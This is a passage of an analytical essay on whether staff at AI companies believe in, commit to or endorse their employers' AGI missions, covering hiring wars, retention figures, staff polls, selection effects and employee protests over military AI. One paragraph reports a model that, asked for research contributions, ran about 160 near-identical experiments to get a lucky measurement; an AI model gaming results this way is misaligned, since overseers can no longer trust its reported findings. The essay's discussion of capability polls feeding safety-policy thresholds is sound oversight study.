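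Altman responded to the departures in a memo to OpenAI's researchers, which Wired reported at the start of July 2025. He predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and wrote that Meta had failed to get its first choices and had gone far down its list. He also announced a review of pay for the whole research organisation and argued that OpenAI's shares could rise much more than Meta's. In August, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving special bonuses to about 1,000 employees. Altman evidently didn't expect the mission alone to keep staff. A company can take these steps without doubting its staff's sincerity, since committed people also have bills to pay and may resent a colleague who earns ten times as much.

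Refusals are also hard to interpret. Amodei said on the Big Technology podcast that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down and that some wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg. But imagine that someone with start-up shares worth $10 million gets an offer of $100 million from Meta, and that her shares will either rise 25-fold or become worthless. If she cares only about money and not about risk, she should stay if she thinks the chance of the rise is above 40%. A selfish believer in AGI might well stay, while an equally selfish sceptic would take Meta's offer. So a refusal may reflect mission belief without any commitment to the mission.

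She might also have been right. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much, when it listed in November 2026. The price of each share rose by less because the company issued new shares in between, but many people who refused Meta's offers must have ended up richer than if they had accepted.

The most famous refusal was temporary. Meta approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, who told Wired in July 2025 that none had accepted. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, turned down a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion with top bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's shares. A few months later he joined Meta for an undisclosed sum. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal and is reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta*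 (2026). Some outlets, including daily.dev in *Meta hires five Thinking Machines Lab founders*, describe the $1.5 billion as what he received.

His first answer may have had little to do with principle. According to The Next Web (2026), investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion in July 2025, and by November it was reportedly discussing a valuation of $50 billion. A co-founder with a hypothetical 5% stake would have had $600 million on paper at the first valuation and $2.5 billion at the second. By April 2026, five of the start-up's founding group had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI.

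Altman's prediction about missionaries is still unsettled. Ethan Knight, a member of Meta's core superintelligence team, left within a month, and two others thought to have left early had never started in their roles there, a Meta spokesperson said in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (The Verge, August 2025). Tulloch resigned in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, which is more considerate than one would expect of a mercenary.

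OpenAI also had trouble keeping people. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported that Metz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in early 2026 and had joined Meta by late August. Barret Zoph, another Thinking Machines co-founder who had gone back to OpenAI, left for Google the same month. At least two of the three who returned to OpenAI had therefore left again before the end of the summer. Nobody has published a full tally of what became of Meta's 2025 recruits.

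### How long people stay

Star researchers are a small and unusual sample. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data such as online profiles, estimated how many recruits remained at each company after two years. It published the estimates in its *State of Talent Report* in May 2025, before Meta's hiring spree.

| Company | Still there after two years | Leaving each year, if the rate is steady |
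|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Anthropic, which talks most about its mission, ranks first for retention, and Meta ranks last. But Google DeepMind is almost level with Anthropic, though its mission statement doesn't mention AGI. DeepMind is based in London, where there are fewer rival employers, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of its British staff had contracts barring them from joining a competitor for up to a year. California doesn't enforce such clauses. Online profiles also rarely show whether someone resigned or lost their job, so Meta's ranking may partly reflect the about 21,000 jobs it cut in late 2022 and 2023.

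SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. If these ratios compare numbers of people, company size explains part of them. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that OpenAI had 770 staff in late 2023 and Anthropic had 300. If every employee at either company had been equally likely to switch to the other, about 2.6 people would have left OpenAI for each one who left Anthropic. Vacancies could explain some of the remaining threefold difference, since Anthropic more than tripled its staff that year while OpenAI roughly doubled its own.

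Newer figures are much more limited. Keenable's *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* lists 20 researchers whose moves between leading labs appeared in the press from January 2025 to August 2026. Twelve went to Meta, eight of them from OpenAI, and three went from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Nine of the 20 moves date from June 2025, when reporters were watching Meta closely. A list like this can show that researchers move from one lab to another but not how often, because it leaves out moves the press didn't report.

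### Why recruits say they came

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and constitution. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy studying how AI might transform or end human civilisation. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives an unusually full account of his reasons and doubts, though he shared it with communications staff at both organisations before publishing it.

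The job appealed to him because it suited his training and because he thought the contents of Claude's constitution might matter in ways nobody had yet foreseen. He also wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about, and to work with people likely to put ideas about alignment into practice. He doesn't list pay among the attractions.

Carlsmith thinks advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, that no company has an adequate plan for preventing it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined Anthropic despite these views. His best guess is that the world is better off with the company than without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think his decision depends on this, since someone can do good inside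 a harmful organisation if their own work there makes things better.

Ana could use that argument to justify taking a job at a company whose release schedule she thinks is dangerous, so taking the job wouldn't necessarily mean she endorses the company's strategy. When someone known for worrying about AI risk joins Anthropic, outsiders may take it as a sign of confidence in the company. Carlsmith published his reservations partly to prevent that. He agrees that his choice conveys some approval, since he would feel less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors.

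Carlsmith also gives reasons why people who share his fears might stay away. Some think they can do more to restrain AI companies from outside. Others worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave too few of them elsewhere. He accepts that this second worry is real and that he is adding to the problem. Strong claims about AGI may therefore put off believers as well as sceptics, since becoming convinced that AGI is near and deadly gives someone new reasons both to work at Anthropic and to refuse.

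He also worried about equity, and wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see Anthropic's shares fall. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all. The reader thought that someone who might conclude that further training was unsafe should first make sure that he wouldn't lose a fortune by doing so. That seems right, because someone who can afford a loss may still want to avoid it, and the objection became stronger as the shares rose.

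Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who joined Anthropic in October 2024, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he was attracted largely by the belief that its founders understood the risks of AGI and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He resigned in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. He remarks that few people leave Anthropic, which fits SignalFire's numbers. His recollection of why he joined may have changed along with his opinion of the company.

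Anthropic asks recruits to tell rival companies why they rejected them, and these explanations could be much better evidence than a few essays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the practice as part of a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to compete for staff. Fore reports that at a conference in 2024, Amodei described asking each recruit to write a list of their reasons and give it to the company they had rejected. He said that after about five lists, the other company gets sick of it and soon has a team doing the same thing.

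Rivals may therefore have many written reasons for choosing Anthropic, but these wouldn't be a fair sample. Amodei asks people who have already accepted, and his suggested wording, "you chose Anthropic because of X", invites them to name a responsible practice. Recruits who came for the shares are unlikely to say so in writing when their new chief executive has asked for the reason. The reasons would be more informative if the companies matched them with the pay each person had turned down.

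### Researchers who doubt the method

LeCun's scepticism about Meta's pursuit of superintelligence may be only part of why he left the company. He left within months of Zuckerberg's announcement that superintelligence was coming into sight, and he said publicly that large language models wouldn't lead there. But before he left, Zuckerberg had also put him under Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of the data company Scale AI, in the 2025 reorganisation, as The Decoder reported. A round of 600 job cuts had also affected FAIR, the research group LeCun had founded.

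Either change might drive out a senior scientist who had no opinion about AGI. LeCun could also raise $1 billion for his own company, which few sceptics can do. A junior researcher with the same doubts might have stayed and said little.

Meta narrowed its research agenda as it made claims about superintelligence. According to The Decoder, FAIR, once an academic-style lab, remained the company's core research unit but now had to supply ideas for training large models as needed. Meta may have made the change because of its new belief in superintelligence, or just out of impatience after its models had fallen behind those of its rivals.

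People who expect AGI can feel constrained too. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, didn't doubt the goal of building AGI, but he left in January 2026 to explore research that he said was hard to do there. Whatever its staff believe, a company that is confident in one method and must spend most of its computing power on it has little left for anything else.

Broader studies find that AI research began to narrow before most companies talked about AGI. Joel Klinger and colleagues, in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), found that the variety of topics had stopped growing and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), reported that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. In most of those years the main employers sold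 search, advertising and online shopping, so AGI claims can't have caused most of the shift into industry, though they may have added to it since. Salaries, data and computing power are more likely causes.

### From 940 staff to 5,300

Anthropic's early employees were a self-selected group. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The company grew from 85 staff at the start of 2023 to about 950 by November 2024. Contrary Research reports that Amodei then slowed hiring to protect quality. He said the company had focused on hiring senior people from leading firms and theoretical physicists who learn fast. These criteria select for ability and don't require any particular belief about AGI.

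The slowdown didn't last. Anthropic's staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. If all of the original staff stayed and were committed to the mission, about 1,710 of the 4,360 newcomers (39%) would also have to be committed for committed staff to make up half the total. If only 70% of the original staff were committed, the figure would rise to 46%. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

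A fall in the share of committed staff may matter less than it seems, because a company with millions of customers needs lawyers, salespeople and support staff, most of whom never decide whether a model is safe to release. A fall among the researchers and managers who make that decision would matter more.

Anthropic's share listing changed what staff had at stake. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. The listing price was $83. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) values employees' holdings at $232 billion in total, or about $44 million per employee.

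The wealth was very unevenly distributed around that average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and that 600 early ones held more than $100 million. If so, the median employee had about $10 million. Someone hired in the autumn of 2026 presumably received shares priced close to their market value, so how much she gains depends on how the share price changes after that.

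The listing could make the staff as a whole either more or less motivated by money. In 2022 the shares were a gamble, and a person who cared mainly about money could find safer ways to earn it. Now that recruits can look up the share price, the job should appeal more to people who want the money. But the listing also makes it easier for early staff to leave. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Those who stayed only for the shares will soon have much less reason to stay. Someone who stays after making $50 million is probably not there for next year's salary, though she may like the work or the status rather than believe in the mission.

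Staff who own shares can't easily use their votes to stop a costly decision. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Other employees also get a special class of shares, but it has votes on only a few matters. If most staff opposed a long pause to protect the value of their shares, they would have to pressure the founders or leave. The change in motives therefore matters mainly because it affects who stays and how hard they work.

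### What could separate mission from money

Most of the evidence on moves doesn't isolate the effect of AGI claims, because the companies that make the strongest claims also tend to offer very high pay, shares that might multiply in value, vast computing power and famous colleagues. Rishabh Agarwal, one of the two researchers who never started in their roles on Meta's core team, said the lab's "talent and compute density" made his choice hard, The American Bazaar reported. He didn't mention superintelligence as a cause in that remark, and said he was leaving because he wanted "a different kind of risk".

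| What else attracts staff | How it can look like mission | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Committed and greedy people both join the best payer | Every offer each person received, including those they refused |
| Equity | A believer stays because she expects the shares to soar | Departures before and after staff can sell |
| Computing power | Anyone who wants to train large models must join a company that has it | Moves between teams with similar pay but different computing budgets |
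| Colleagues | People follow a friend or an admired researcher | Moves by whole teams, counted separately from moves by individuals |

Even a complete set of offers wouldn't show how much mission matters, because there are so few companies to compare. If Anthropic pays less than Meta for the same person, the difference could come from its mission, its colleagues, its location or the expected rise in its shares, and comparing the two companies can't separate these causes. It would help to follow one company as its claims change. Meta's turn to superintelligence in June 2025 would have been an ideal case if Meta hadn't raised its offers at the same time. OpenAI changed the wording of its mission more quietly, and its records of applications before and after the change might show whether candidates noticed.

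Anthropic's stock market listing is closer to an experiment. Two engineers who joined a few months apart may have had similar skills and opinions, but one received shares at a far lower price and is now several times richer. Neither could have known how large the gap would become. If the richer recruits leave much faster once they can sell, money was keeping them there. If both groups leave at the same low rate, something else is keeping them, and forecasts recorded when they were hired could help show whether it is belief.

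To learn about people who never apply, researchers would have to look outside the companies. Before any recruiter had contacted them, doctoral students in machine learning could be asked which AI companies they would refuse to work for and why. Researchers could then track where the students went. A student who thinks AGI is nonsense and one who thinks it will kill everybody might both refuse to work for the same company.

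## What surveys show about staff beliefs

No AI company seems to have published a survey of its whole staff about its mission, though some may run one privately. Companies have published votes and polls on narrower questions, such as when AGI will arrive or whether a new model could do a junior researcher's job. These results are some evidence of mission belief, but almost none of mission commitment or of whether staff endorse their employer's strategy.

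### Votes on when AGI will arrive

Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely, but half the lab bet on AGI arriving within 15 years, or by about 2035. The other half would have included anyone who expected it in 20 years as well as anyone who thought it impossible, so doubting that AGI would come by 2035 was common at OpenAI in 2020. Staff saw the vote mostly as a fun way to bond, and people may answer an office game more boldly than a questionnaire.

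Conjecture (2023), a small AI safety start-up, published a more detailed poll of 23 people from across its teams, taken in April 2023. They estimated the probability that an inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 70%, and nobody gave less than 10%. Only 18 answered a question about when AGI would arrive, and most of them chose 2030 or 2035. Conjecture suspected that they were relying on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community's forecast was 2031.

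### Could a model replace a junior colleague?

Anthropic has polled staff on whether its models can automate AI research, which they can judge from their own work. The answers matter because Anthropic's safety policy places more requirements on the company once its models can do this. As early as May 2025, Anthropic included a staff survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the new model's abilities and risks. By early 2026, its models were passing most of its automated tests of research skill, so the company based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a poll of 16 employees.

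Anthropic showed the questions to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but concludes that the poll did little to establish this. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it.

The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the results would have looked unanimously reassuring. The questionnaire's title named the risk level that the answers would help to rule in or out. The question appeared in a table of abilities that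 "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 chose a higher answer anyway. Anthropic then messaged only those five to ask what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but rechecking only the high answers could lower their number and not raise it.

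Two months later, Anthropic reported a poll of 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It did not hold follow-up conversations this time, though it suspected they would again have lowered the numbers.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People polled | 16 | 18 |
| First answers of 50% or more | 5 | 5, including one person who thought the model could already do the job |
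| Follow-up | Anthropic messaged those five | None |
| Published result | Nobody thought the model met the threshold | One person thought it did, and four gave it a 50% chance within three months |

Going by the published results, staff became more impressed between February and April, but their first answers barely changed, from 31% to 28%. Neither figure is precise. Even if the 18 respondents behind the 28% figure had been a random sample of research staff, the true share could have been anywhere from about 10% to 53%.

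Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no new poll on this question. Anthropic relied mainly on daily use of the model and judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Staff opinion presumably still shaped that judgement, but outsiders can no longer see how many staff held each view.

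In these polls, AI company staff had an incentive to understate what their models can do, because a high answer could mean stricter requirements and a slower launch. People usually suspect them of exaggerating. Carla, the believer who joined for the shares, might tick "unlikely" on the form even after telling her friends that AI will soon do everyone's job.

### How much more staff say they get done

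Anthropic's staff have sounded far more enthusiastic when the company asked how much its models help them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28% and 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

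A sceptic like Ben could honestly say that Claude has quadrupled his output without believing that AGI is close. Anthropic estimates that a gain of this size makes overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

The self-reports may also be too high. In an early-2025 METR trial, 16 software developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them from outside the big AI companies. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group it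 examined, possibly because they knew how far the developers in the trial had misjudged their speed. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Code output offers a partial check. Anthropic's engineers wrote about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, and in July METR (2026) used that increase to estimate how much more researchers were achieving overall. In the simplest version of its model, the gain is

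U = 8^β,

where β is the share of research work that consisted of coding before AI. If coding was half the work, an eightfold increase in code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive. For the staff's fourfold estimate to be right, coding would have to have been two-thirds of the work. METR found that the result depends little on how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. But the model treats all code as equally useful, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

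### Questions the polls leave out

Some of the people Anthropic interviewed for its 2025 survey talked about the long-term future. One engineer said that "in the long term I think AI will end up doing everything", and a team lead said, "Nobody knows what's going to happen." Anthropic did not count how many colleagues agreed with either.

The way Anthropic recruited respondents would have made such a count hard to interpret. It got 68 of its 132 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about Claude. It also wrote to 207 people on 20 teams, and 64 of them (31%) replied. If it had asked whether AGI was near and all 64 had said yes, the share of believers among the 207 could still have been anywhere from 31% to 100%. Anthropic also warns that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their responses weren't anonymous.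 They would have even more reason to be careful when answering questions about the mission.

A better survey would draw a random sample from every department and have an outside body collect the answers anonymously. It could measure mission belief by defining AGI and asking when it will arrive. It could measure commitment by asking whether respondents would vote for a delay that halved the value of their shares, and strategy endorsement by asking which of the company's recent decisions they would reverse. Ana and Esther would give similar answers to the first two questions and differ only on the third.

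The survey should also ask whether respondents had kept an objection to themselves in the past year, and why. Groups that support whistleblowers could ask the same question of people who would never trust a form from their employer. But most of these respondents would probably have already thought about reporting something, so the results couldn't show how common silence is among all staff.

### Researchers outside the companies

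To tell whether staff beliefs are unusual, we need to know what other researchers think. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of these, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The industry group therefore had at most 18 people, and the published averages are consistent with a group of 14. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

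| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The people in industry answered much as the academics did, while the safety researchers answered differently from both. So few people were in industry that small differences mean little, and the category would include an engineer at a bank as well as one at OpenAI. But nothing in the answers suggests that working on AI for a company is enough to make someone believe AGI is near.

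The Forecasting Research Institute found similar results in a much larger project, which regularly surveys a panel of several hundred specialists. In November 2025 it reported no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, though the typical expert expected less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

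Researchers have also doubted those companies' method. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun agreed with most of his field on that question, although his view was a minority one at work.

Dates are harder to compare because the answers depend so much on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the two ideas sound alike. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently can move the median by 10 to 15 years. So comparing OpenAI's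 staff vote with the 2047 figure tells us little about how much more optimistic the staff were.

Several of these answers are out of date. The 2047 median was already 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before, and Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. The respondents to Field's survey and to the one Fortune reported had not seen Mythos Preview, which passed Anthropic's thresholds for top human performance on nearly all of its automated research tasks. In the 2025 survey of Anthropic's staff, more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude, but they were using models several generations older than the current ones. Most of the AGI dates that staff at OpenAI and Conjecture chose are still in the future.

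### How a majority can form without anyone changing their mind

Even if a good survey found that most of a company's staff believe AGI is near, this would not necessarily be evidence that it is, although the staff know the technology well. The company could have such a majority only because people who already believe AGI is near are more likely to work there.

A hypothetical AI company can recruit from 1,000 researchers, 200 of them believers and 800 sceptics. If believers are five times as likely to join, the company might recruit 10% of the believers (20 people) and 2% of the sceptics (16 people). Believers would then make up 56% of the staff on day one, compared with 20% of the eligible researchers.

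The share then rises as people leave. If 10% of believers and 20% of sceptics leave each year, the ratio of believers to sceptics after t years is

0.25 × 5 × (0.9/0.8)^t.

The 0.25 is the ratio of believers to non-believers among eligible researchers. The 5 reflects differences in who joins, and the last term reflects differences in who stays. After three years the ratio is 1.78, so 64% of the remaining staff are believers, although nobody has changed their mind.

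If the company keeps hiring the same mix of people at the same rate, the share slowly approaches 71%. In a company growing as fast as Anthropic has, it would stay closer to 56%, because most of the staff would be recent hires.

Much weaker sorting could explain OpenAI's vote. If a quarter of all AI researchers in 2020 had expected AGI within 15 years, they would have needed to be only three times as likely as other researchers to join OpenAI to make up half its staff.

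Conjecture's poll suggests that sorting can strongly affect what a company's staff believe. Nobody there put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, while in a large survey that Field cites, only about 40% of researchers put it above 10%. The questions weren't identical, but the gap is wide. Conjecture wasn't building the most capable models, so its staff probably hadn't learned of the danger from a system that outsiders couldn't use. A company that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe will attract people who expect one, and they may then strengthen one another's fears.

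A survey result is evidence for a belief only if we would be less likely to see that result if the belief were false. In the invented company, 64% of the staff would be believers whether AGI was three years away or fifty, so that figure isn't evidence that AGI is near. The believers could still be right, just as a volcano could erupt even if the geologists at its observatory were especially keen to work there because they feared an eruption.

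### What staff can see and outsiders can't

AI company staff use new models before the public does, and they know which experiments worked. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, with help from private information from Anthropic, and judged it likely to be more capable than any model then public. Staff can therefore fairly say that they are forecasting from better evidence than outsiders have. The fears that anonymous employees described to Axios in November 2026 concerned models that outsiders had never used.

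Believers may also have known more before they joined, as Amodei's group did about scaling. If those who joined AI companies had understood scaling early, part of that fivefold difference would reflect good judgement.

Access to a model can also make people less impressed. In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had made major research contributions by itself. When the company investigated, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In one case the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. An outsider who saw only the model's best results would miss failures like this.

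Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree sharply about when AGI will come. Early access to a model is also more useful for predicting the next six months than the next ten years. Many employees have no special access, so if a company's accountants are as sure about AGI as its researchers, the accountants' confidence probably didn't come from seeing an unreleased model.

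### Telling knowledge from selection

A company could start by recording every recruit's forecast on the first day and again each year. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical recruits, 56% of whom are believers when they join. In the first column, believers and sceptics leave at different rates and nobody changes their mind. In the second, 15% of each group leaves each year, and about a fifth of the sceptics who stay become believers.

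| After three years | Sorting alone | Changed minds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Believers since day one | 405 | 341 |
| Sceptics who became believers | 0 | 52 |
| Remaining sceptics | 228 | 221 |
| Share of staff who are believers | 64% | 64% |

A single survey in the third year would give the same result in both cases. Only the earlier forecasts would show that 52 people had changed their minds.

Those 52 may not have learned anything, though. They could have picked up the belief from the chief executive's talks or from friends at lunch, or come to hope it was true because they own shares. To separate these causes, a company could give a new model to half its researchers, chosen at random, a month before the rest. Both groups would hear the same talks and own the same kind of shares. If the researchers with early access changed their forecasts first, the model would be the likely cause. The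 evidence would be stronger if their colleagues made the same change after getting access. The experiment would also show whether using the model makes people more sceptical.

This would show that the model had changed people's minds, but not that their new beliefs were more accurate. Testing accuracy would require insiders and outsiders to forecast events that can be checked within months. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The questions would have to concern things like independent test results, because staff could forecast their own company's launch date using inside information.

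Anthropic's April poll comes close to such a test, since four people gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of matching an entry-level researcher within three months. In September the company said that even a later model was well below its human researchers and engineers. If Mythos Preview did not reach the entry level in time, those four would each score 0.25, where lower is better, and a colleague who had privately said 10% would score 0.01. The person who thought the model could already do the job would score worst. That result would favour the less impressed insiders, but it would rest on one question, and the company that asked it also decided the answer.

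Outsiders provide another check, because they eventually use many of the same models. Their forecasts should move towards those of staff after release if staff were right because of what they saw early, but the gap should stay about the same if staff differed only because believers had joined. Since OpenAI's 2020 vote, forecasts outside the companies have moved a long way towards the date that half its staff chose. This counts somewhat in favour of those staff, though their forecast may have come from good judgement about public evidence rather than from secret models. It is also only one vote at one company, and people remember it partly because the company went on to succeed.

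## When staff have acted together

Thousands of AI company staff have signed open letters. Signing under one's own name can carry a risk, so a signature is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. Letters also give some idea of whether people who share a company's mission defer to its leaders or resist them. But the number of signatures depends on much more than how many people agree with a letter.

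### How a letter gathers names

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how two nearly identical groups can behave very differently. Suppose 100 employees all mildly support a letter. One signs at once, another will sign when she sees one name, a third when he sees two, and so on up to someone who waits for 99, so everyone ends up signing. If the employee who was waiting for one name is replaced by someone who waits for two, the letter gets only one signature, even though the other 99 people are the same.

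Staff who are afraid of their managers will wait until more people have signed a letter. If the managers support it, refusing to sign may become the riskier choice. Anonymity helps cautious people to sign, and organisers can still check where they work. An anonymous signature is good evidence of what someone thinks, but not of what they would give up for it. It also puts less pressure on a company, because its leaders can't tell whether an intern signed or the person who trains their best model.

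### Two protests against military work

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from drones. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the company to leave the programme. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than one in 20 signed. About a dozen people resigned, and Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Google then chose not to renew the contract.

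The signers didn't need an opinion about AGI, so Ben, who doubts that it is coming, could have signed as readily as Ana, who fears it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces passages in which they argued that Google should not be "in the business of war" and should promise never to build warfare technology. They added that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, which gave managers who were unmoved by the ethics a commercial reason to listen. The signers had little to gain personally and risked annoying their managers, but skilled engineers could find other jobs.

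Their victory didn't last. Google published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons but removed that pledge in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

A year later, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to keep to the same two limits. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wanted staff at each company to know where staff at the other stood, so that the Pentagon couldn't play the companies off against each other. This is a sensible answer to Granovetter's problem, since people waiting for others to act need to see that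 someone has.

The letter grew quickly. Lee (2026) reported that it had 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI on Friday 27 February. A day later it had 573 and 93, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and Fortune (2026) later put the total at nearly 900. When Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared, about half of the signers had let the organisers publish their names. Google had about 187,000 employees, so its 573 signers were 0.3% of the workforce. OpenAI had several thousand, so its 93 signers were probably 1% to 3%.

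The Decoder reported that more than 100 people who worked on AI at Google also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Dean was already sympathetic and later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Neither company held to the limits in the way the signers wanted. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's position. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Both the staff and the customers may have influenced that decision.

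Google signed its own deal in April. Close to 600 employees had signed a new letter when news of the talks leaked, and by early May about 1,000 had, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

Part of the reason may be that fewer people protested. A thousand signers were about 0.5% of Google's staff, compared with almost 5% in 2018. Former employees gave Nolan several explanations: layoffs had made staff more nervous, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, and many employees didn't know about the deal because Google never clearly announced it. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how many would have objected if they had known.

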